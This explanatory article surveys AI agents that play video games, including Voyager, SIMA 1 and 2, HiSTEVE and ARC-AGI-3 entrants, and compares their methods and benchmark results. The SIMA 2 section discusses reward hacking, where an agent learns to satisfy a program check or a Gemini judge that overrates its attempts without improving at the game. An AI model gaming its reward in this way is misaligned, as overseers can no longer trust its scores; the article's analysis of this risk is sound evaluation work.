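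However, the researchers guided Dreamer 4 towards the diamond with a fixed sequence of subgoals, so the test did not require knowing the recipe, which is the kind of thing a language model knows best. The remaining difficulty was mostly control, and learning to predict Minecraft video prepared an agent for that better than learning from general text and images.

### Voyager: GPT-4 writes programs that play

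*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), from researchers at NVIDIA and several universities, takes nearly the opposite approach. It puts GPT-4 in a harness that repeats a loop and never changes the model's weights.

GPT-4 first proposes a task. Its prompt contains the character's inventory, health, position and surroundings, the tasks completed and failed so far, and an instruction to propose something new that is not too hard. In a desert, for instance, it would make sense to collect sand or cactus before looking for iron.

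GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function to carry out the task. The function can use ready-made commands based on Mineflayer, a programming library for controlling Minecraft characters. The prompt also includes the five most relevant programs from earlier tasks.

The harness runs the function and sends any messages and errors back to GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe and got an error, because Minecraft has no such item. It then rewrote the function to make a wooden axe from acacia planks. In a separate call, GPT-4 reads the character's new state and judges whether the task is complete. If it isn't, GPT-4 suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the harness asks for a different task.

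When GPT-4 judges that the function has worked, the harness stores it in a skill library with a description of what it does, so later functions can build on it. Voyager therefore improves with experience, as Yao wants agents to do, and chooses new tasks partly based on its past failures. But this experience is stored as text and code outside the model.

In 160 prompting iterations, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs, and a diamond tool in one run after 102 iterations.

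Wang and colleagues then emptied the inventory, started a new world and set four tasks that Voyager had not practised, with a limit of 50 iterations each. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded and, in parentheses, the average number of iterations.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's skill library | 1 (39) | 1 (30) | 0 | 2 (30) |
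| Voyager without the library | 2 (36) | 3 (30) | 3 (27) | 3 (26) |
| Voyager | 3 (19) | 3 (18) | 3 (21) | 3 (18) |

Voyager completed every task in every run with its skill library, and nearly all of them without it. For these tasks, stored skills mainly saved time. They also helped AutoGPT, because a skill written as ordinary code works for any agent that can call it.

Without the library, Voyager never made a diamond tool in 160 iterations of open exploration, but it made a diamond pickaxe in two of three runs of at most 50 iterations when the researchers asked for one. In the second test GPT-4 had a specific goal to break down into steps, while during exploration it could pursue anything new. So the figure of one diamond tool in three runs probably understates what Voyager could do on request.

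Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system to see how much each contributed. Proposing tasks at random cut the number of items obtained by 93%, mostly because some tasks are impossible if attempted too early. Removing GPT-4's check of its own success cut the number by 73%. The system obtained 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when the weaker GPT-3.5 did. So the harness mattered a great deal, but it could not make up for a weaker model.

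A newer model did not necessarily do better either. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) put GPT-4o into the same harness, where it took 19 iterations to make a stone pickaxe, compared with 11 for the original Voyager. It made an iron pickaxe within 30 iterations in two of three runs, while the original succeeded in all three. Wang and colleagues wrote their prompts for GPT-4, which may explain the decline, though some of it may be chance because there were so few runs. Adding screenshots did not help GPT-4o gather resources, but it allowed the agent to build simple structures such as poles and stairs. GPT-4o classified 20 of 50 building attempts as successful, and the researchers confirmed 18 of those.

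GPT-4's prior knowledge of Minecraft was flawed. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. Voyager could recover because the game returned an error and GPT-4 could try again.

### What Voyager did not have to do

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with AutoGPT, ReAct and Reflexion, three ways of prompting a language model designed for text-based tasks, which the team adapted to Minecraft. Voyager's most impressive ratios, such as making wooden tools 15.3 times faster, are relative to these agents. The team chose not to compare Voyager with agents that play from pixels, because Voyager uses a high-level programming interface and the comparison would not be like for like.

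They were right to decline, because Voyager doesn't work from the screen image. It receives its position and the names of nearby blocks and creatures as text, while VPT's agent had to work these out from pixels. One command to mine a block can replace all the aiming and button-holding that RL from scratch failed to learn. Hafner and colleagues note that Voyager gets about as far through Minecraft's tools as DreamerV3, but relies on a layer of software that people built specifically for the game. In the invented example from earlier, GPT-4 provides the 95% chance of choosing the right task, and Mineflayer provides most of the ability to carry it out.

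The scores are also in different units. Wang and colleagues count prompting iterations, each of which can include a long stretch of play. The pixel-based agents' scores are success rates in games of ten minutes, half an hour or an hour. Voyager's result of one diamond tool in three runs therefore cannot be converted into a figure comparable with VPT's 20% or Dreamer 4's 0.7%.

Voyager showed that a language model can complete a wide range of Minecraft tasks without weight updates. It set itself dozens of different tasks and completed them, and it could make a compass or a golden sword the first time someone asked. VPT's agent and DreamerV3 each trained for millions of steps to learn one chain of items, and neither could take requests. Language models have a real advantage in knowing what to do, but Voyager is no evidence that they control a character better than specialized agents do.

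Voyager's results are also weak evidence about unfamiliar games, because Minecraft is among the most popular games in the world and GPT-4's training data presumably included many guides to it.

### The agents of 2025 and 2026

Recent Minecraft agents try to combine a language model's knowledge with the kind of control VPT has. *GROW* (2026) traces the development of these agents. STEVE-1 built on VPT and added short text instructions. ROCKET-1 used a vision-language model to reason about a scene and direct a separate low-level controller. More recently, researchers have trained vision-language models to act in the game directly, often by imitation. *GROW* adds a method for training such agents with RL. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also applies RL across many Minecraft tasks after large-scale pretraining, and in its tests the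 agent gets no coordinates or other hidden game information.

*HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results so far with the ordinary controls. Its agent has a controller and a planner, both based on vision-language models. The controller starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model, and turns a short instruction and a first-person image into mouse and keyboard actions 20 times a second. Its developers taught it facts about Minecraft, then trained it to imitate players, and finally used RL, mainly to make it more reliable in menus, where a small cursor error can ruin a whole operation. The planner keeps notes on progress and chooses the next subtask from a list of those the controller can perform.

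HiSTEVE scores 85.0% on MineStudio Bench, a set of short tasks, 20 percentage points above the strongest competitor Tang and colleagues tested. On OpenHA, another test of short tasks, it scores 37.4%, only 0.6 points ahead. The planner and its notes matter more for longer tasks. With the same controller, the full harness had more than twice the success rate of a version that moved on after a fixed time. Better control of individual actions did not bring comparable gains on its own. These results suggest that long tasks depend heavily on both knowing what to do and being able to do it.

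One of the long tasks Tang and colleagues highlight is making an iron pickaxe from scratch. In 2022, VPT's agent did that in over 80% of its ten-minute games and often went on to find diamonds. For this one chain of items, the language-model agent, HiSTEVE, is not an obvious improvement. Its advantage is that a user can give it a different goal without retraining it. HiSTEVE also keeps a fair amount of VPT's design. Its action format follows VPT's, and RL is still the last stage of training.

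General-purpose models can now also do some of this without a specialized controller. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could navigate Minecraft reconstructions of real places, including Buckingham Palace and Midtown Manhattan, and visit named locations in order. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the 180 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 73.9%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 23.9%. In more than half of the failed attempts, the model did not reach its first destination.

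Like Voyager, these models act by writing commands and short scripts. But the commands are simple, such as turning or walking forward for two seconds, and the models have to navigate from screenshots and a map while the game keeps running. Cao and colleagues hid the exact coordinates of the destinations and switched off automatic route-finding. The scores show that the best models can now find their way around from the screen, which Voyager could not see in 2023. The tasks involve no crafting or mining, so the scores don't measure how close these models are to obtaining a diamond.

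## SIMA 1 and SIMA 2: the same games before and after a language model

Google DeepMind's two Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agents, SIMA 1 and SIMA 2, allow a closer comparison than the Minecraft agents did. Both follow a user's instructions in 3D video games, seeing only the screen and acting through a keyboard and mouse, and DeepMind trained them on largely the same games. SIMA 1, from March 2024, contains no pretrained language model, while SIMA 2, from November 2025, is a version of Gemini, Google's main language model, with further training on gameplay.

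DeepMind had long built agents for single games, from Atari to StarCraft II. Google DeepMind (2024) announced SIMA 1 as a shift towards one agent that follows instructions in many games, and said that high scores were not the aim. A typical task is to walk to a spaceship or collect carbon. The SIMA agents are therefore a test of how much a language model helps an agent follow instructions across many games, not of whether a language model can beat an AlphaZero-style specialist at its own game.

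### SIMA 1: copying players in many games

Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, trained SIMA 1 by behavioural cloning. They paid people to play commercial games such as Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, as well as several environments built for research. Some people played freely, and descriptions of what they did were added afterwards. Others played in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other following them.

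SIMA 1 did not use RL, which would have been hard with commercial games. Each copy of a game needs its own graphics processor, so the team could not run hundreds or thousands of copies at once, as RL projects often do. Commercial games also have no built-in check for whether a player has, for example, made a pile of rocks to mark a spot, so most instructions had no ready-made reward.

Two of SIMA 1's vision components were pretrained, one to match images with text and the other to predict video. Its language component started from random weights, and Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) point out in *SIMA 2* that this limited it to the vocabulary of the players' annotations. Most of SIMA 1's tasks took less than about ten seconds.

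An agent that copies people can learn to do whatever is usual in a scene and ignore the instruction. If there is a carrot on a cutting board next to a knife, cutting the carrot is a good guess whatever the user wants. Abi Raad and colleagues countered this with a technique called classifier-free guidance, which adjusts the agent's choice of action as it plays:

$$\pi_{\text{CFG}} = \pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) + \lambda\,\bigl(\pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) - \pi(\text{image}, \cdot)\bigr)$$

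$\pi$ stands for the network's scores for possible actions, the dot marks a missing instruction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the user says "jump" while the character is running down a road. Continuing to run might score 3 with or without the instruction, while jumping scores 2 with it and 0.5 without it. Without the adjustment, the agent would keep running. With $\lambda = 1$, jumping's score rises to 3.5 and running's stays at 3, so the agent jumps.

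Abi Raad and colleagues tested SIMA 1 on 1,485 tasks in seven environments. For each environment, they also trained a specialist with the same method and pretrained vision models, but only on recordings from that environment. SIMA 1 did 67% better than these specialists on average. The team then trained agents on all but one environment and tested each agent on the one left out. In Goat Simulator 3, the agent that hadn't trained on the game did about as well as the specialist. Agents new to a game tended to be good at skills most games share, such as walking somewhere or grabbing an object identified by its colour, while specialists tended to be good at skills particular to the game.

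Training on many games beat training on one even before DeepMind added a language model. But the specialist agents, each trained on recordings from a single environment, had also learned by imitation. A specialist trained by RL might have done much better, but nobody ran that comparison.

Pretraining helped SIMA 1 too. Without the pretrained vision components, its overall score was clearly lower, although in three of the seven environments the difference could have been due to chance. SIMA 1 still played much worse than humans. On a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced players and 11% for an agent that received no instructions. The judges failed anyone who did something irrelevant first.

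### What DeepMind changed

SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Gemini model. Bolton and colleagues chose it over the more capable Gemini Pro because a 3D game keeps running while the model computes its next action. The agent receives recent screen frames, the user's instruction, and its own earlier reasoning and replies. It then writes text in a fixed format, which software turns into key presses, mouse movements or a message to the user.

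The team fine-tuned the model on gameplay mixed with ordinary Gemini pretraining data. Most of the gameplay consisted of recordings of people, with their instructions and key presses. These recordings do not include the players' reasons. ByteDance had dealt with this by asking its annotators to think aloud, while DeepMind had Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue to fit a fairly small number of good recordings. The team calls the result bridge data because it connects reasoning and conversation with action. Some examples include moments when the agent should do nothing, so that it learns to stand still once it has finished.

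RL from verifiable rewards came next. Contractors started at random points in the games, looked around and suggested things a player could do from there. Each task had a starting point, an instruction and a function that checked for success. The team dropped any task that a person could not finish in the time allowed. The agent also earned rewards for correctly answering questions about what was on the screen.

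SIMA 1 used neither a language model nor RL, and DeepMind introduced both in SIMA 2, so language models didn't simply replace RL here. Adding RL at that point makes sense if RL needs an agent that already succeeds some of the time, as a fine-tuned Gemini presumably did.

### Scores in the training games

Bolton and colleagues report that SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the ten training environments, and came close to experienced human players. The improvement was about the same on tasks that programs judged and tasks that human raters judged. This is reassuring because SIMA 2's rewards in RL also came from programs, and the agent might have learned to pass their checks without doing the task as a person would understand it.

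Differences in testing and training complicate the comparison with SIMA 1. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), notes that the tests had become much harder since 2024, so SIMA 1's scores are lower than its original ones. Some of the new tests penalize an agent that keeps acting after it has finished, and SIMA 2's bridge data specifically teach it to stop. If the SIMA 1 in this comparison is the 2024 agent, it had also never learned to act in three of the ten environments (Hydroneer, Wobbly Life and Space Engineers).

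The human scores are also a little low. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and people often failed because they were slow to start or the connection lagged. They did better without the time limits, particularly in combat, one of SIMA 2's weaker areas.

A bigger problem is that SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in its base model, its data and its use of RL. Bolton and colleagues do not report what each change contributed to success in the games, so there is no way to tell how much of the doubling came from language pretraining.

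Some of SIMA 2's abilities almost certainly came from its language model. Its gameplay training was entirely in English, yet it follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin. Shown emojis of an axe and a tree, it chops down a tree. When a user asked it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there. SIMA 1 could do none of this because it could not understand words missing from its gameplay data.

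### Games that neither agent had practised

DeepMind kept two games out of training, so neither agent had practised in them. One was Minecraft, tested with 50 tasks from the MineDojo benchmark. Gemini's training data surely included a good deal of writing about Minecraft, so this tests whether the agent can use that knowledge. The other was ASKA, a Viking survival game that first went on sale in June 2024 and about which far less has been written.

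SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft categories, while SIMA 1 completed only two types of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. The count of 26 makes SIMA 2 sound more reliable than it was, because each task had 15 different starting worlds and a category counted even if SIMA 2 did not succeed in all of them. SIMA 2's average success rate was over 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each game, which is a large gain over an agent that could do almost nothing.

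In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little besides open the map or pick up an object right beside it. It failed when asked to find a campfire, although it had seen campfires in other games. SIMA 2 said it would look around, spotted a possible campfire in the distance, walked over and reported that it had found one.

Bolton and colleagues also tried SIMA 2 in The Gunk, an adventure game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. The agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions throughout. It had never used such a device, but it inferred from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it should hold down the left mouse button. Game designers write these prompts for new players, and an agent built on a language model can read them too.

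For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, these players succeeded in about 19% of a subset of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a subset of the ASKA tasks. Bolton and colleagues suggest that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a human newcomer, but they caution against relying too heavily on any direct comparison. People tended to run out of time, whereas the agent tended to explore badly.

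The human baseline also covers only the first few minutes of play. The team used only first attempts because players had learned too much about the game within two or three tasks to still count as newcomers. SIMA 2 has a short memory and does not learn between tasks without retraining. After an hour of play, the humans would probably have done much better than SIMA 2.

### Gemini without gameplay training

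Although much of this comes from Gemini, Gemini plays poorly without gameplay training. Bolton and colleagues tested it on the program-judged tasks in the ten training environments. Despite considerable effort on the prompts, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the tasks and Gemini Pro in 7.0%. They conclude that competent action in 3D worlds does not simply emerge from pretraining on language and images.

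The larger model scored less than four percentage points higher than the smaller one, while gameplay training took the smaller one close to human level. Even SIMA 1, which had learned its language from annotations, did much better in these environments than Gemini Pro. As in Minecraft, pretraining gave the model much of the knowledge it needed but little of the skill to control the game.

Speed may explain part of the failure, since a model that reasons before acting can miss a three-second deadline even if it understands the task. The figures are also for Gemini models from 2025. A newer model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can navigate Minecraft from screenshots using simple commands, might score well above 7% on DeepMind's tasks without gameplay training. The 2025 result still shows that SIMA 2 was more than Gemini connected to keyboard controls.

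### What gameplay training cost

Training a language model on key presses can damage what it knew before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Other researchers have found that training on actions alone can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation, so DeepMind kept pretraining data in the training mixture. Bolton and colleagues measured how far SIMA 2 had fallen below the original model on tests of coding, mathematics and science, as a percentage of the original model's score.

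| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model had answered 60% of the science questions correctly, for example, SIMA 2 would have answered about 48% correctly. Bolton and colleagues call the losses minor, which seems to understate them for science and mathematics. The losses are small compared with losing the ability to converse, and RL did not clearly worsen them, since mathematics recovered somewhat while coding and science fell a little further. But they would matter for an agent that had to do serious reasoning between key presses.

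One way around this is to leave the harder reasoning to another model. Bolton and colleagues connected SIMA 2 to Gemini Pro, which periodically reviewed the recent video, wrote the next instruction and kept a running summary as its memory. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a multi-step diagram. HiSTEVE divides the work similarly.

### Gemini as task-setter and judge

SIMA 2's main training depended on people, who played the games and suggested most of the tasks. Bolton and colleagues also tested whether the agent could then learn a new game without them. They used two other Gemini models, one to set tasks and one to score the attempts.

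The task-setter proposes a task that the agent can probably do from the current state of the game, and SIMA 2 attempts it. The reward model then scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted effort. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The scored attempts go into a growing collection, which the team uses to train the next version of the agent. The task-setter can also identify weak skills and set more practice in them.

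The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* likens SIMA 2's use of Gemini to Voyager's use of GPT-4. But SIMA 2's practice changes the model's weights, while Voyager's did not. In that respect SIMA 2 is closer to AlphaZero, and Bolton and colleagues cite an essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton in favour of learning from experience. However, SIMA 2's rewards can be wrong because they come from another model's assessment of a video, whereas AlphaZero's came from the actual result of each game under the rules of chess.

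Bolton and colleagues first tried the loop in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it passed the success threshold on all of them and scored higher on average than people who had played ASKA for several hours.

Those scores came from the same kind of Gemini judge that had supplied the rewards. The team had tuned the judge's instructions to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of attempts. If the judge overrates some behaviour, training will teach the agent to do more of it, and the score will rise even if the agent has not got better at the game. This would be reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. ByteDance's comparable judge for UI-TARS-2 also overrated some attempts, counting too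 many failures as successes.

A second experiment is more convincing because the game provided the milestones. This time the task-setter chose what to practise, focusing on skills needed to progress in ASKA. SIMA 2 had struggled with the game's unusual crafting menu, and the task-setter gave it extra practice until it learned to use the menu. Afterwards a person guided each version of the agent through the game from the beginning. The self-trained agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

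The team also ran the loop inside Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates a 3D world from a description and updates it as the player moves. SIMA 2 practised finding things in generated city scenes, and its scores rose on nearly all those tasks, often by 25 points or more. Its scores also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The tasks were mainly navigation, and Gemini was again the judge, so the experiment is only an early sign that such training can transfer.

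In all of these experiments, the agent had already learned from a large amount of human play before the loop began. Removing people from the later stages of training is useful because human recordings are expensive and a new game has none. But the experiments don't show whether a similar loop could start with an untrained Gemini, which succeeds in about 3% of tasks.

### Reception and later agents

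Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result. According to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he said that earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded, and that playing in real time from the screen alone is "hard mode". Other groups already train vision-language-action models for robots, and DeepMind hopes the approach behind SIMA 2 will lead to better robots. Togelius was open to this idea but said the real world is harder than a video game in some ways and easier in others.

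DeepMind released SIMA 2 only to a small group of academics and game developers. It lists the agent's weaknesses as including difficulty with long, multi-step tasks, a short memory and imprecise control. SIMA 2 still appears among the projects on DeepMind's website, and other groups have built similar agents. *GameWorld* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for such agents, describes several, including Lumine and NitroGen. Lumine handles perception, reasoning and action in one vision-language model and adapts to new 3D games with some fine-tuning for each. NitroGen infers players' actions from online gameplay videos, as VPT did for Minecraft.

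DeepMind's most striking game result since then came in October 2026, when it reported that four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, its newest general model, had finished Minecraft by killing the dragon at the end of the game. It took them 27 hours, 605 deaths and 2,783 programs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. They played on the Easy setting. Unlike the SIMA agents, but like Voyager, they wrote code for Mineflayer and never saw the screen.

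Because the agents played by writing programs, they didn't have to react in fractions of a second. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) reports that their code was running only about 40% of the time, and that they spent the rest reading results and deciding what to do next. A keyboard-and-mouse agent that stood still for more than half the game would fail most of SIMA 2's tests. SIMA 2 can keep up with a game in real time but has trouble with long tasks, while the Gemini 4 agents stuck to one goal for more than a day.

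## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games with no instructions

ASKA was a better test than Minecraft of how SIMA 2 handles unfamiliar games, but even ASKA has campfires and berries, and a language model can learn what those are for from its training text. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, removes most of this help. The player gets no instructions and no stated goal, and the games contain no words or familiar objects. If language-model agents depend on training text about particular games, they should do badly here, and agents that learn by trial and error should have their best chance.

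### How the games and the scoring work

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, built 135 of these games and describes their format in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. Nothing changes until the player acts, so slow reasoning doesn't put a model at a disadvantage. The player can tell it has succeeded only because the next level begins.

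*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes ls20, a game whose rules the player has to work out by acting. The player moves around a map and has to change the shape of a key until it opens the exit. Later levels add a step limit that the player can extend by collecting refills, then make the key's colour matter too, and eventually hide part of the map.

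The designers assumed players had only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that one shape can enclose another and that some things pursue goals. They avoided conventions like green for "go". Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set.

To set a standard, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game. The baseline for a level, $h$, is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that completes the level in $a$ actions scores

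$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, and later levels count for more. In official tests of frontier models, ARC Prize ends the attempt once the model has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the testers' logs that they would have averaged only 48% on the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 other games, which it calls semi-private, and keeps the last 55 fully private for its annual contest. Both hidden sets are harder than the public one and mostly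 use different mechanics.

### The 2025 preview contest

ARC Prize tried out the format in the summer of 2025 with a month-long contest on three public and three hidden games. StochasticGoose, which Dries Smit developed at Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58% and 18 levels completed.

StochasticGoose is a four-layer convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. It predicts which actions will change the current screen and favours those. It learns to make these predictions while playing, from the actions it has already tried. In one game, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned which parts of the screen were clickable. A game controlled by clicking offers 4,096 possible actions on every turn, so ruling out the useless ones saves a lot of time.

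This neatly gets around the sparse rewards that defeated World of Bits, because the agent gets feedback after every action on whether the screen changed. However, the network learns nothing about the goal, so it still has to find the winning combination by chance, from a shorter list of options.

Three of the other entries relied on language models. The table compares them with the two winners on the hidden games.

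| Agent | Method | Score | Levels | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network trained during play | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of visited screens, plus a small network | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Fluxonian | Language model writing code | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Play Zero Agent | Language model and random play | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 |
| Tomas Engine | Language model (crashed often) | 3.70% | 1 | 79 |

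The contest ranked agents by levels completed, so Blind Squirrel took second place despite scoring lower than Fluxonian. StochasticGoose used about 14,200 actions per completed level, and Fluxonian used about 2,400. The rules allowed about 288,000 actions in total, and StochasticGoose used 89% of them. Fluxonian had to wait for GPT-4.1 before each action and took only about 4,000 actions per game.

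Slowness only partly explains Fluxonian's result. Rudakov and colleagues gave a random agent the same 4,000 actions per game, and it completed six hidden levels, while Fluxonian completed five. Fluxonian, a language-model agent, therefore did no better than chance on these unfamiliar games in 2025.

The contest is weaker evidence for RL than StochasticGoose's win suggests. Rudakov and colleagues had entered an agent that does no learning. It records every screen it has reached and every action it has tried there, then heads for the nearest untried action, starting with objects that look like buttons. It completed 12 hidden levels in the official run, where a bug trapped it in loops, and a median of 16 when the researchers reran it at full length. That is close to StochasticGoose's 18, so the winner probably owed most of its result to searching fast and skipping useless clicks. ARC Prize acknowledged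 that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by random search.

### Scores below 1%

For the full benchmark, ARC Prize generally rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among frontier models, at 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%.

StochasticGoose's score of 12.58%, about 25 times that of Opus 4.6, is not directly comparable with it because the games, scoring and setup differed. ARC Prize scored StochasticGoose on three games and the models on 55, which it had designed to resist StochasticGoose's kind of search. The preview scoring, as ARC Prize describes it, also compared action counts directly, while the new formula squares their ratio. If a person needs 50 actions for a level and an agent needs 14,200, the new formula gives the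 agent about 0.001%. In practice, the agent would be stopped after 250 actions, because the limit is five times the human number. The contestants also built their agents for these games, while the models got a short general prompt and no tools.

The models' failures were real, however. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Their knowledge of other games often hurt their play, because they mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game with the key, as the brick-breaking game Breakout.

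The models also had trouble turning observations into a plan. In one game, Opus 4.7 noticed within six moves that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern. In another, it completed the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did. The mistake happened not to matter on that level, but Opus 4.7 repeated it on the next one and failed because of it.

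### StochasticGoose's makers switch to a language model

Tufa Labs entered the 2026 contest with a different agent, The Duck, which won the first milestone prize at the end of June. It runs Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available language model with 27 billion weights. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* rules out internet access during evaluation, so entrants cannot call the largest commercial models and have to run smaller ones locally.

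The Duck treats each game as a programming problem. The model writes a few lines of Python, runs them, takes an action and looks at the result. It can view the board as an image or as a grid of characters, or zoom in on a region. When the model's memory fills up, the harness drops the oldest messages. ARC Prize (2026) reports that hand-made tools hurt performance, and that the Duck's team credited its progress to image input and better base models. The second and third prizes went to agents that ran another open model, Google's Gemma 4.

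This is good evidence that language models have displaced the older method, because the same group had won with that method on the same family of games. Reading about a particular game could also hardly have helped. But the new scoring rule had made brute force useless, so StochasticGoose's design would have failed regardless of what replaced it. An RL agent that explored more sparingly might have stayed competitive for longer, but it would have had to learn an entire game from random weights in perhaps a few hundred actions, whereas DreamerV3 had 100 million steps to learn Minecraft.

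Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, in results released on December 4 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). 4,923 teams competed, according to a press release by the runner-up, Fields Model (*Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, 2026). Fields Model finished 1.40 percentage points behind Tufa Labs, and a team from NVIDIA finished 11.86 points behind Fields Model. These scores are for agents built for the contest and tested on the fully private games, so they do not show how the teams compare with frontier models.

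### What a model can remember between moves

Frontier models improved quickly over the same months. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. It keeps the model's visible replies in the record, so the model can leave itself notes, but after every action it discards the private reasoning the model writes before replying. According to OpenAI, the harness also deletes the oldest part of the record once it exceeds 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record holds about 40 screens at most, while a person can need 50 actions to finish a single late level.

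The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long record with a summary so that the model doesn't lose the beginning. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses both features in its own products. OpenAI had argued for the change in July, when the two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to a sixth.

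ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the Provider Adapter but matters a great deal with the Standard harness, where Astra nonetheless did better with no private reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize does not explain why. Perhaps Astra does its reasoning in its visible reply when private reasoning is switched off, and the harness keeps that reply, while at low effort it reasons in private and the harness deletes that reasoning.

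TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that spread widely after the launch. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison is between those two scores. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models and thinks a truly general system should manage with it. The Provider Adapter is arguably closer to what the human testers experienced, since people remember their plan from one move to the next.

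*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the harness one step at a time on the public games, keeping GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged.

| Change to the harness (cumulative) | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, board shown as text | 13.33% |
| Board shown as an image | 47.32% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66% |
| Continuous conversation with compaction | 65.82% |
| Two files for the model's own notes | 70.05% |
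| Every past screen stored for the model to look up | 94.10% |
| Exact colour values on request | 99.00% |

Showing the board as an image brought the largest single gain. But when Han and colleagues switched the finished harness back to text, the score barely changed. A screen takes up about 4,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a grid of numbers and about 300 as an image. Images may therefore have helped at first mainly because they let more of the game's history fit into memory.

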